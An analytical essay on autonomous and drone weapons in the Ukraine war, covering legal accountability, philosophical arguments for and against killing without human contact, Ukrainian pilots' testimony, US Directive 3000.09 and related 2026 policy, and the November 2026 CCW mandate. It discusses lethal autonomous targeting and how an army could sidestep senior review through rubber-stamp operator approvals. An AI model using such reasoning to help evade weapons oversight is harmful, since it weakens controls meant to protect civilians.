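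The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Carey is right about who has the duties. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is probably right that few people will go to prison, but he overstates the gap in criminal law. If an attack begins at launch, as the ICRC holds, then the launch is the specific attack, and prosecutors can ask what the commander knew at that moment. The protocol makes it a grave breach to wilfully launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, even if the commander had no particular victim in mind. A commander who had test results and a traffic count for the third road in the table could hardly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable.

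The remaining gap in accountability comes mostly from ignorance. The less a commander tests the weapon and asks about the road, the harder it is for a court to prove he knew. Article 57 should prevent this by requiring him to do everything feasible to find out, but failing to take precautions is harder to punish as a crime than deliberately attacking civilians.

The same arguments apply to an operator with ten drones. He gets 120 requests an hour and has about 20 seconds for each. If 5 percent of the flagged trucks are civilian, he sees six of them an hour, and if he catches four, he approves two strikes on civilian trucks. An investigator reviewing one of those approvals will see that the operator looked at a truck for 20 seconds and misidentified it. An army board might well recommend a reprimand, as one did for the Patriot officer in 2003. Under the gap argument, nobody is guilty, because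 the operator made an honest mistake and the commander never saw the truck. Under Carey's argument, the commander is responsible, because he or his planners chose the ratio and could have calculated in advance that it would lead to two mistakes an hour. With three drones, the operator would have been busy only a fifth of the time and could have taken a second look.

The second argument is stronger here. Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and what is feasible for an operator depends on how many drones someone else assigned him. It would be unfair to hold him to the standard of a pilot flying one drone.

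The case against the commander is even stronger if he lets the drones attack whenever the operator doesn't answer within 30 seconds. The operator did not decide on those strikes, and the commander in effect approved them all at launch, as he would have with a weapon that has no link. The state is equally liable either way, though the owner of the van would still have to prove whose drone it was.

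## The moral arguments for and against killing without human contact

An attack can comply with the law of armed conflict and still be morally wrong. People who object to drones on moral grounds often merge two questions: whether it is wrong to kill from a place of safety, and whether it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill. An argument against one practice may not apply to the other. A pilot who steers a cable-guided drone from a bunker is fairly safe but chooses whom to kill, while an infantryman under fire who launches a drone to search the next tree line is in great danger but lets software choose.

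### Strawser's duty to protect soldiers

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2010 that killing from safety is often a duty and not just a permission. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the principle behind the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A commander who orders a soldier to achieve a good goal must not expose him to a lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
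2. Some military goals are good.
3. Drones can achieve some of these goals without endangering a pilot and without making the attack less just.
4. In those cases the commander has a duty to use drones.

The first premise is hard to deny, since few people think an army should send a soldier to defuse a bomb if a robot can do it equally well. Strawser also denies that drones are morally new. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his description of them as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving the warrior away from his enemy. Anyone who accepts artillery and missiles has already accepted most of that distance.

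The second premise limits who can use the argument. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) points out that a duty to keep soldiers out of danger is less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. A Ukrainian commander defending a town can use Strawser's argument, but a Russian commander ordering strikes on petrol stations can't, though he may well believe his goal is good.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer thought that soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, accepting some danger to themselves in doing so. According to Hall, Jai Galliott follows Walzer in arguing that drone warfare violates the principle of proportionality. The 1999 Kosovo war illustrates their concern, since about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody in combat. The military ethicist Martin Cook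 observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews.

Olsthoorn replies that drones can remove this conflict. Because nobody is on board, they can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and give the pilot a better view of the people below. Sending a crewed aircraft to show a willingness to take risks might endanger both the crew and the civilians.

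Strawser's argument is convincing as long as the pilot can see the target. A drone without a radio link makes its crew safer still, but the pilot can no longer check the target just before the strike. Part of the crew's extra safety then comes from putting bystanders at greater risk, which is what Walzer objected to. The argument therefore supports piloted drones much better than autonomous weapons, at least until software can recognise targets as reliably as a pilot.

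### Kahn's objection to riskless killing

Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale, argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that a war in which one side takes no risks loses its moral basis and has to become more like policing. Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, sets out similar reasoning in more detail:

1. Killing is normally murder, so soldiers need a special justification for it.
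2. The enemy soldier's guilt can't be the justification, because he is there on his government's orders and did not decide to start the war.
3. The justification is self-defence, since each soldier threatens the other.
4. If one side can kill without danger, the other side's soldiers no longer threaten it.
5. The safe side therefore loses its justification for killing them.

Policing differs from war because a police officer needs a reason to shoot a particular person. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy, but a police officer can't shoot a sleeping suspect for belonging to a group.

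Kaempf concedes that armies have rarely been evenly matched and that each seeks as large an advantage as it can get. He is troubled by extreme cases such as Kosovo, but he doesn't say when an advantage becomes too large. His third premise also implies that some killing most people accept in war is wrong. The poet Robert Graves, who fought in the First World War, once decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. Walzer sympathises with him, but the shot would have been legal. Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College thinks such reluctance rests on a mistake, because soldiers in war aren't owed an equal chance.

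Kahn's argument works better when applied to armies instead of individuals. The bather couldn't hurt Graves while washing, but he would soon be back in his trench with a rifle. In that case, a pilot may kill a soldier who can't reach him, as long as the soldier's army endangers the pilot's army.

The war in Ukraine easily meets that condition. Both armies suffer heavy losses, and the pilots themselves are prime targets. Večernji list's *Mladić koji se bori za Ukrajinu* describes Rubikon, a Russian unit formed in 2024 that hunts drone operators and supply vehicles 10 to 40 km behind the front. Ukraine now copies its methods. One Ukrainian platoon sends several drones after a single Russian pilot, some to break open the nets protecting his bunker and another to fly in. Its commander, Yurii Butusov, says that killing pilots is the main goal because replacements are slow and expensive to train.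 Kateryna Avdieieva, a Ukrainian drone operator interviewed in Ward's *In war you can't start over*, has flown from positions about a kilometre from the Russian lines. The crew that took over one of her positions ended up in a firefight with Russian infantry.

Kahn's objection would become harder to answer if Fedorov's plan worked on both sides and no people remained in the kill zone. The two armies would be equally safe, but there would be no more mutual risk between their soldiers than in a one-sided war. A Ukrainian operator could still justify killing Russian soldiers as defence of others, because their army threatens Ukrainian towns, and this justification doesn't depend on his being in danger. It is probably a better justification than mutual risk, but a Russian operator attacking the same towns can't claim it, so the two sides would not have the equal moral right to kill that Walzer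 and Kaempf assume.

### Sparrow's responsibility argument

Autonomous weapons raise a separate problem, which the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow described in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that an army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family in an aid van. Sparrow considers three candidates:

- The programmer. If he warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and it made a choice that he couldn't predict, blaming him is unfair.
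- The commander. His orders did not determine which vehicle the weapon would attack.
- The machine. Punishing it makes no sense because it can't suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using an autonomous weapon is wrong because nobody can justly be blamed for what it does. He compares it to sending children to fight, since a child soldier acts too independently for his commander to control him but is too young to bear the full blame. The law places the duties on whoever launches the weapon, but Sparrow asks whether blaming that person would be just.

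The step about the commander is the weakest of the three. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park doesn't choose whom it bites, but people rightly blame him for the bite. A commander who knows how often his drone's software mistakes vans for army trucks is in much the same position. Sparrow's argument is stronger against a machine with far more freedom, whose mistakes nobody could have estimated.

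Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the main test is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, not responsibility. They think some autonomous weapons will pass this test. They also argue that the lowest total number of deaths does not settle the matter. Invented figures for one month of attacks on supply roads illustrate why this makes a difference.

| | Drone crew killed | Civilians killed by mistake | Total |
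|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drones | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Autonomous weapon A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomous weapon B | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Both autonomous weapons reduce total deaths. But weapon A makes both crews and civilians safer, while weapon B saves crews by doubling the deaths of civilians, who never agreed to fight. Weapon B seems unfair even though it saves two lives overall.

This is a better test than Sparrow's because it depends on what happens to people, but nobody outside the armies has the numbers to apply it, and the armies may not have them either. If weapon A kills one of the three, the test can also offer a family only proof that the risk was fair, and they may reasonably want more.

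### Heyns's argument from dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to pause work on autonomous weapons. He warned that they might make mistakes, but his argument from human dignity would apply even to a weapon that made none. He argued that taking a life is acceptable only if someone considered whether this person had to die and could have decided otherwise. Software does not understand death, so it kills a person because he matches a target profile, and the objection applies even if he was a lawful target.

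One objection to this is that artillery crews don't consider each man in a trench either, so requiring it would rule out most killing in modern war. Someone defending Heyns could answer that the gunner at least decides to kill the people in that trench, whereas nobody decides to kill the particular man a searching drone finds. The difference is real but small, because the commander did decide to kill people in that area.

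A harder reply is that better weapons would save lives. If weapon A in the table killed three civilians where pilots killed four, insisting on pilots would mean that one more civilian dies so that a human makes every choice. People do accept such rules, including the ban on torture, even when breaking them might save lives. But anyone who relies on the dignity argument has to openly accept the extra death, which is difficult to justify to the victim's family.

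The dignity argument is strongest against a weapon that targets people, much weaker against one that targets trucks, and irrelevant to an interceptor that destroys drones.

### Arkin's better-behaved machine

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that, because people behave so badly in war, machines could come to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A frightened soldier shoots early because waiting may get him killed. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is more certain. It also wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

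Terajima (2026), in *Survival is 'just a bonus'*, reports an incident in eastern Ukraine that shows the problem he wants to solve. Last summer a Russian soldier walked out of a house in an abandoned village, claiming to surrender, and pulled out a grenade. A Ukrainian reconnaissance team killed him within seconds. That gives the team good reason to shoot sooner next time, perhaps at a man who really is surrendering. A robot sent to meet him could wait, since a grenade would destroy only a machine.

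But a remotely piloted drone already has this advantage, because the people below it can rarely hurt the pilot. So in Ukraine, Arkin's machine has to do better than a pilot at a screen rather than a frightened rifleman. Pilots still get tired and bored, and many of them hate the enemy. The Russian pilots who reportedly hunted civilians in Kherson region were not acting out of fear, and software programmed in good faith to attack only army trucks would have left those civilians alone.

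Arkin's case is most vulnerable at the word "honest", because a machine that follows rules well follows whatever rules its owner gives it. A drone can't refuse a target profile the way some soldiers refuse an order to kill civilians. Human refusal is unreliable, as Kherson shows, but an army that has replaced its soldiers with software faces no risk of it.

A lower error rate per attack can also go together with more deaths if the number of attacks rises. If pilots carry out 100 attacks and 4 percent kill a civilian, there are four fatal mistakes. If software halves the error rate but leads to 300 attacks, there are six. Olsthoorn describes a similar effect with American drones, which may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would in the same strike, but which the United States also used in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where sending crewed aircraft was not an option.

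### What pilots say about killing by video

Heyns expects some benefit from having a human decide to kill, while Arkin expects that to cause trouble. The accounts of Ukrainian drone pilots give some support to both views.

The Kyiv Independent interviewed six former pilots for *You try not to look at the face*. Dmytro Havinskyi, a 50-year-old father of three, hunted Russian soldiers with small Mavic drones until 2023. His main rule was never to look at their faces or into their eyes, because a face "could stick with you for the rest of your life". He says the screen works as a filter and that he was usually fine the next day, but he has realised that "something is still lingering" inside him. He also thinks nobody should enjoy killing.

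Others did enjoy killing. Mariia, 28, calls killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and compares it to scoring points in a video game, though she describes the excitement as a way of protecting her mind. Yehor, who commanded a drone company, watched wounded Russians trying to shoot themselves and cheered them on with his team. In 2022 he had treated the wounds of a Russian who was surrendering. He says that his ability to see Russians as human has since fallen "to zero", and that the last moments of his best friend, who died beside him, still haunt him.

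These accounts only partly fit the best-known theory about killing from a distance. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had worked with Vietnam War veterans, thought a soldier could bear killing either by seeing the enemy as less than human or by being so far away that, to his mind, the victim didn't exist. He thought distance made hatred unnecessary because bomber crews saw only blips. Ukrainian drone pilots are far away but see arms, legs and faces. Havinskyi dealt with this by not looking, while Yehor and Serhii, a 26-year-old who thinks he killed about 130 people, relied on hatred. Peter Lee, who studied British Reaper drone crews, found that physical distance doesn't automatically detach people emotionally. He told the Kyiv Independent that trauma can affect pilots years later.

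The interviews contain few accounts of mercy. Near Bakhmut in 2023, Havinskyi received an order to kill a soldier with a serious leg wound who was trying to crawl behind cover. He thought it was wrong to finish off the wounded, but he told himself that the man would bleed to death anyway and dropped a second grenade. Serhii at first opposed killing the wounded but came to think it necessary. Nadia Volkova, a Ukrainian lawyer, told the newspaper that drones have not changed the legal protection of wounded soldiers who are out of the fight. She added that filming the strikes makes violations easier to prove.

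Physical closeness doesn't guarantee mercy either. Yehor treated one enemy's wounds at close quarters, but he also saw his friend die at close quarters. The reconnaissance team in the abandoned village was near enough to see the soldier's hands but had no time to spare him. The pilot has time to show mercy but may not want to.

Six people who had left the job and were willing to talk to a reporter can't show how most pilots behave. A pilot who broke off attacks out of pity might not want his former comrades to read about it. A count of abandoned attacks would be far better evidence. The Ukrainian army may have much of the data for one, since AFP's *Art, maths and killing* (2026) reports that Brovdi's command post records and analyses drone attacks. The scoreboards on its walls show the number of targets destroyed.

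However, the interviews weaken one form of the dignity argument. A pilot who avoids looking at his victim's face has given up part of what Heyns wanted a human to contribute. He can still refuse, though he seldom does, and he can say later what happened. The public knows about the order to kill the crawling soldier because the man who carried it out was troubled enough to mention it. There would probably have been no witness if a drone with no link to an operator had killed the soldier.

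### A country fighting for survival

Some people think that a country in Ukraine's position is in too much danger to have this debate. They argue that Russia is trying to destroy Ukraine as a state and already uses drones that appear to pick their own targets. If Ukraine limits itself while Russia doesn't, they say, more Ukrainian soldiers will die and Russia will take more ground, and nobody has a duty to help his own country lose. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". He expects this to always conflict with international law to some extent. Ukraine's own rules, however, prohibit fully autonomous operation.

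The usual objection is that each side can claim to be fighting for its country's survival, as Russia's leaders do. Their claim is much weaker, because Russia invaded and could end the war by withdrawing and still exist as a country. But a limit that stops applying whenever a government believes its survival is at stake would fail in the wars where it matters most, since most governments at war can persuade themselves of that.

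Walzer allowed a narrow exception, which he called a supreme emergency. He thought it could excuse Britain's bombing of German cities while Nazi victory was a close danger and Britain had no other effective weapon, but not the bombing that continued after the danger had passed. By that standard, the case for ignoring limits should weaken as Ukraine's position improves, as it did this autumn near Lyman.

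The survival argument also justifies less than it first appears to. It can support autonomous interceptors over a city, and perhaps an autonomous weapon over a supply road where jamming prevents a pilot from controlling a drone. It can excuse skipping tests, or sending out a drone that kills everything it sees, only if doing so helps the country survive, and killing residents and surrendering soldiers hardly does.

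A related worry is that any advantage will be short-lived. Ukraine has already copied Russia's fibre-optic drones, and Russia has copied Ukraine's ground robots. If both armies adopt weapons that hunt people, soldiers and civilians on both sides will be in more danger than before. Ukraine may still reasonably prefer a war in which both sides have such weapons to one in which neither does, because it has fewer soldiers. Russia might prefer that neither side had them, but build them anyway for fear that Ukraine will.

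Brovdi, Ukraine's drone commander, seems to see the danger but carry on regardless. He calls drones "the plague of the third millennium". According to TechRadar, he told the Daily Telegraph, "Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be." He was talking about the current phase of development, in which armies combine AI with drones and robots, and said he didn't mean to frighten anyone.

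His warning deserves some weight because his career depends on these weapons. But no one can check it, and he was wrong in 2024 about how soon drones would fly without pilots. It also fits well with his push for Ukraine's allies to build drone forces faster and for Britain to create a separate drone branch, as Ukraine has done. He can consistently give this warning and call for a faster buildup if he thinks no country can safely stop alone.

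## What armed forces require and what states have agreed

A country that fears falling behind can still set rules for its own armed forces and try to agree on common rules with others. The United States has the most detailed public rules, in a Pentagon directive from 2012 that it reissued in 2023. Governments have discussed common rules in Geneva for 12 years, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write some.

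### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", binds the US military. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is almost the same as the ICRC's. The Federation of American Scientists quoted that definition from the 2012 version, and the current text has barely changed it. A weapon whose operator has selected the target, such as a drone with terminal guidance, is semi-autonomous.

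The current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. A fibre-optic drone would probably count as a hand-guided munition.

The directive's central rule calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that "will" had replaced "shall" in the new text, which could make the rule sound less like an obligation. A Pentagon official said the change wasn't intentional.

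The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, including some who work under it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". The policy rules of the 2023 version don't contain it either. Yet in June 2026 the Pentagon said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That statement wrongly implies that the US military may not field a drone that hunts trucks without a link to an operator. The directive allows such a drone if its developers get permission.

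The directive is more specific about place and time. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the period and area its commander intended, and a weapon that can't do so must stop or request input from its operator. A drone without a link can't request input, so it would have to stop. This requirement is close to Michael Carey's autonomy map, but the directive doesn't specify how large the area may be or how recently somebody must have checked it for civilians.

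It also requires controls that make clear what the operator has to do and what the machine will do by itself. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003, not realising that one would fire, needed such controls.

### Two approvals and four exemptions

Anyone in the US military who wants an autonomous weapon has to get past senior officials twice.

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it.
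2. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. A very different target profile would probably require new approvals. A routine software update might not, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who decides which updates are routine.

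Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review, though not testing or legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, while an operator supervises.
- Autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again with an operator supervising.
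- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The first exemption does not cover a drone that attacks only marked targets while its link works but is meant to choose its own when jammed. Such a drone has an autonomous mode and needs the review. In the 2012 version, the US Department of Defense stated that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not pick new targets for itself after losing contact. The policy section of the 2023 version leaves that sentence out.

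The two defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people. An interceptor could guard a supply robot in the kill zone without senior approval, but a gun that shot at soldiers approaching the robot would need that approval. This limit doesn't protect people inside a targeted object, as Patriot's two mistakes in 2003 showed.

The Pentagon can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, according to Human Rights Watch, which knew of no weapon that had needed the review by 2019. The review, the strictest part of the directive, may therefore have had little use so far, and the Pentagon could most easily justify skipping it during a war. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notifying Congress of waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law.

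### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year thereafter. The order did not replace or suspend the directive, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of what the update should look like. It calls for the military to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for AI systems to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. Taken literally, that would exclude a drone without a link, since nobody can monitor it after launch. But the definition covers all military and intelligence uses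 of AI, and the Pentagon could easily read "as needed" loosely.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that month to ask how it would balance speed against the risk that an enemy tricks autonomous weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians. Any rewrite should address that risk, because an enemy who knows a weapon's target profile could try to make a civilian truck match it.

The Pentagon had already revised a related document, its targeting doctrine, in April without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes today's practice as "human in the loop" and also describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. It says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but that relying on AI alone raises serious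 moral and legal dilemmas. In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future.

Congress may set more of the rules than the Pentagon does. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review into law. The bill would also require that operators can supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the military keep records of how the weapon chose its targets. Drones without a communications link would struggle to meet those two requirements. A timer might count as a way to stop one, but any records on board would be destroyed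 when the drone exploded, so the crew would have to save the software version, target profile and map before launch. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it probably didn't mean to ban such drones. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and as of that summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

The Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its own principles for responsible AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether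 anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Most had taken at least first steps towards the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

### What AI companies can refuse

A company can try to limit by contract how an army uses its software. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Liang writes that the Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

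Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into a general rule. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier can therefore still restrict the use of its AI in autonomous weapons, but it risks losing the American government as a customer if it insists on those terms.

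The outcome matters more for software that plans campaigns and drafts target lists than for small drones. A drone that targets propane tanks needs only a narrow image classifier, which an army can train itself and run on a cheap computer. The Zaporizhzhia drones contained an Nvidia computer that the company told the New York Times it doesn't sell in Russia, but buyers can get it second-hand. Neither of the two main international export-control arrangements covers autonomy software for small drones, according to Hindustan Times.

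### Britain, Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel

The other five countries say less in public about what a human must do, and what they say is often easier to satisfy.

| Country | What it says it requires of people | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgement, plus senior approval of most autonomous weapons | What is appropriate, and when to waive the review |
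| Britain | Human involvement that suits the context | Who decides that the context no longer needs a human |
| Ukraine | A human decision; no fully autonomous operation | Whether the human chooses the target or only the technology |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Almost everything |
| China | No use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, narrowly defined | Most weapons that choose their own targets |
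| Israel | Human approval of targets that software proposes | How long and how strictly people check |

Britain's defence ministry said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate" human involvement. The armed forces minister made much the same point less carefully when he asked for a human in the loop and the power to remove that person "when required". His two demands are compatible if he meant them for different cases, such as an interceptor and a drone over a road. But officers can't use them as a rule unless someone writes down which cases require a human in the loop and which don't.

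Ukraine has a clearer prohibition, but its defence ministry's assurance that a human decides whether to use AI guidance does not specify who picks the target. If the prohibition already applied in 2024, the reported test near Bakhmut would have broken it.

Russia has argued in Geneva for years that the existing law of war is enough and that each state should decide how its people control their weapons. Under that view, the drones over Zaporizhzhia would need a lawful target but no special permission. A petrol station is usually not a lawful target.

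In 2018 China took a position that sounds stricter, telling the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, among them that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn beyond what people expected. A drone that switches itself off at a set time and runs software its makers froze before launch would fall outside that definition, even if it chose every target itself.

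Israel's best-known systems propose targets and leave approval to people. The Israeli military told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders can't verify this account, but if it is right, the human check comes earlier and may be more thorough than the first reports suggested.

### No maximum operator ratio

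Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum operator ratio in its policy rules. Neither Liang's account of the Senate bill nor the Red Cross proposal, as its supporters summarise it, mentions one. Britain, Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel have no publicly known limit, but armies may set one in unpublished orders. China does advertise high ratios. In January its state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones, a claim nobody outside China has verified.

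The American categories do not depend on the number of drones per operator. If one operator must approve each attack by 100 drones, the drones are semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even if the operator has only two seconds for each decision. If the same drones attack trucks unless the operator vetoes the attack, they are autonomous and need approval twice. An army could therefore avoid the review by requiring an operator to approve each attack without giving him time to consider it.

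The directive's requirement that controls let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets could close this gap. A tester could keep adding drones to a system until operators started approving known false targets, then set the limit below that point. This would work better than one limit for all weapons, because five drones over a busy road can be harder to supervise than 50 over an empty one.

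### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and would require enough human supervision for somebody to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The table compares how the American directive and the Red Cross proposal would probably treat weapons that Ukraine and Russia use or are said to have used.

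| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance, pilot marks the truck | No senior review | Outside the proposal |
| Supervised interceptor guarding a power station with staff | Probably no senior review | Allowed within limits |
| Drones that attack trucks unless the operator vetoes it | Senior review twice | Allowed within limits, if he has time to veto |
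| Linkless drone that hunts army trucks in a set area and time | Senior review twice | Probably not allowed, because nobody can step in |
| Linkless drone that hunts people | Senior review twice | Banned |

The last row shows the main disagreement, which is over weapons that target people. Under the directive, the officials who review weapons that target trucks also review these and may approve them, whereas the ICRC would ban them. A ban is simple to state and avoids relying on software to recognise surrender, but an army short of infantry would give up a weapon it badly wants against enemy infantry.

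The fourth row, supervision, is harder to agree on. A drone without a communications link can still keep to a small area and a short time window, as in Carey's proposal, so the first three limits don't exclude it. A supervision requirement does, at least if it means that a person must be able to intervene during the attack. Armies at a heavily jammed front want autonomous weapons mostly because jamming prevents a person from intervening. If the treaty requires supervision only "where possible", it will permit most of the weapons they want. Without those words it will ban them, and states that are building such drones are unlikely to sign.

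Compliance would be difficult to check under either version, because investigators would probably have to rely on wreckage after a strike, as Hindustan Times notes. A ban on target profiles for people would be somewhat easier to check than a rule on supervision, because code listing "person" as a target would itself be evidence of a violation, unless the army had encrypted it.

### From the experts' text to the November mandate

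States have held their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict or ban mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so another protocol would be the natural place for rules on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, and any one of them can block a proposal.

In early September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons and sets out the limits that should apply to them. It had not been published by late October, according to Hindustan Times. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the text as a set of elements for a possible instrument and says the experts left its legal nature open. Agreeing on content was still an achievement after so many years, but states can accept strong wording more easily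 when they don't yet know whether it will bind them.

Other governments then tried to start real negotiations. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that two draft mandates were also under discussion by the end of that month. The table compares them with the mandate that the convention's review conference adopted in November.

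| Mandate | Task | Time | Legal status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, October | Negotiate a draft protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Binding on states that join |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Binding on states that join |
| Adopted, 21 November | Develop an instrument | Two years | Open |

The review conference began in Geneva on Monday 16 November and was due to finish that Friday, but it ended at nearly 4:45 on Saturday morning, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a handful of words. One was "negotiate", which some delegations refused to have in the mandate, the conference president, Julien Thöni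 of Switzerland, said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The states settled on "develop" instead.

The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. It is reportedly due to meet in March and August 2027. Thöni said the work should establish which weapons the law of war already allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The mandate does not require a treaty, and any state can block the recommendation in 2028.

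### Who wanted what

The United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). For years American diplomats have said in Geneva that existing law already covers these weapons and that non-binding guidance is enough. This position fits US domestic policy, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons case by case. A treaty banning weapons aimed at people would rule out some of those approvals.

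Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, regretted that procedural disagreements such as the one Russia raised had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention. That review would have covered mines and incendiary weapons, which are killing people now.

European states took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed formal negotiations together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to Khaama Press. Since 2022, France, Germany and several other European countries have argued for banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law and regulating the others, roughly the division Thöni described. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward.

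Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how bad the outcome was for them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu told A News that the way to one "is still open". The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticised it for not setting out the steps towards new rules. Rain Liivoja, a legal expert, described the decision as one that nobody wanted but everyone could live with.

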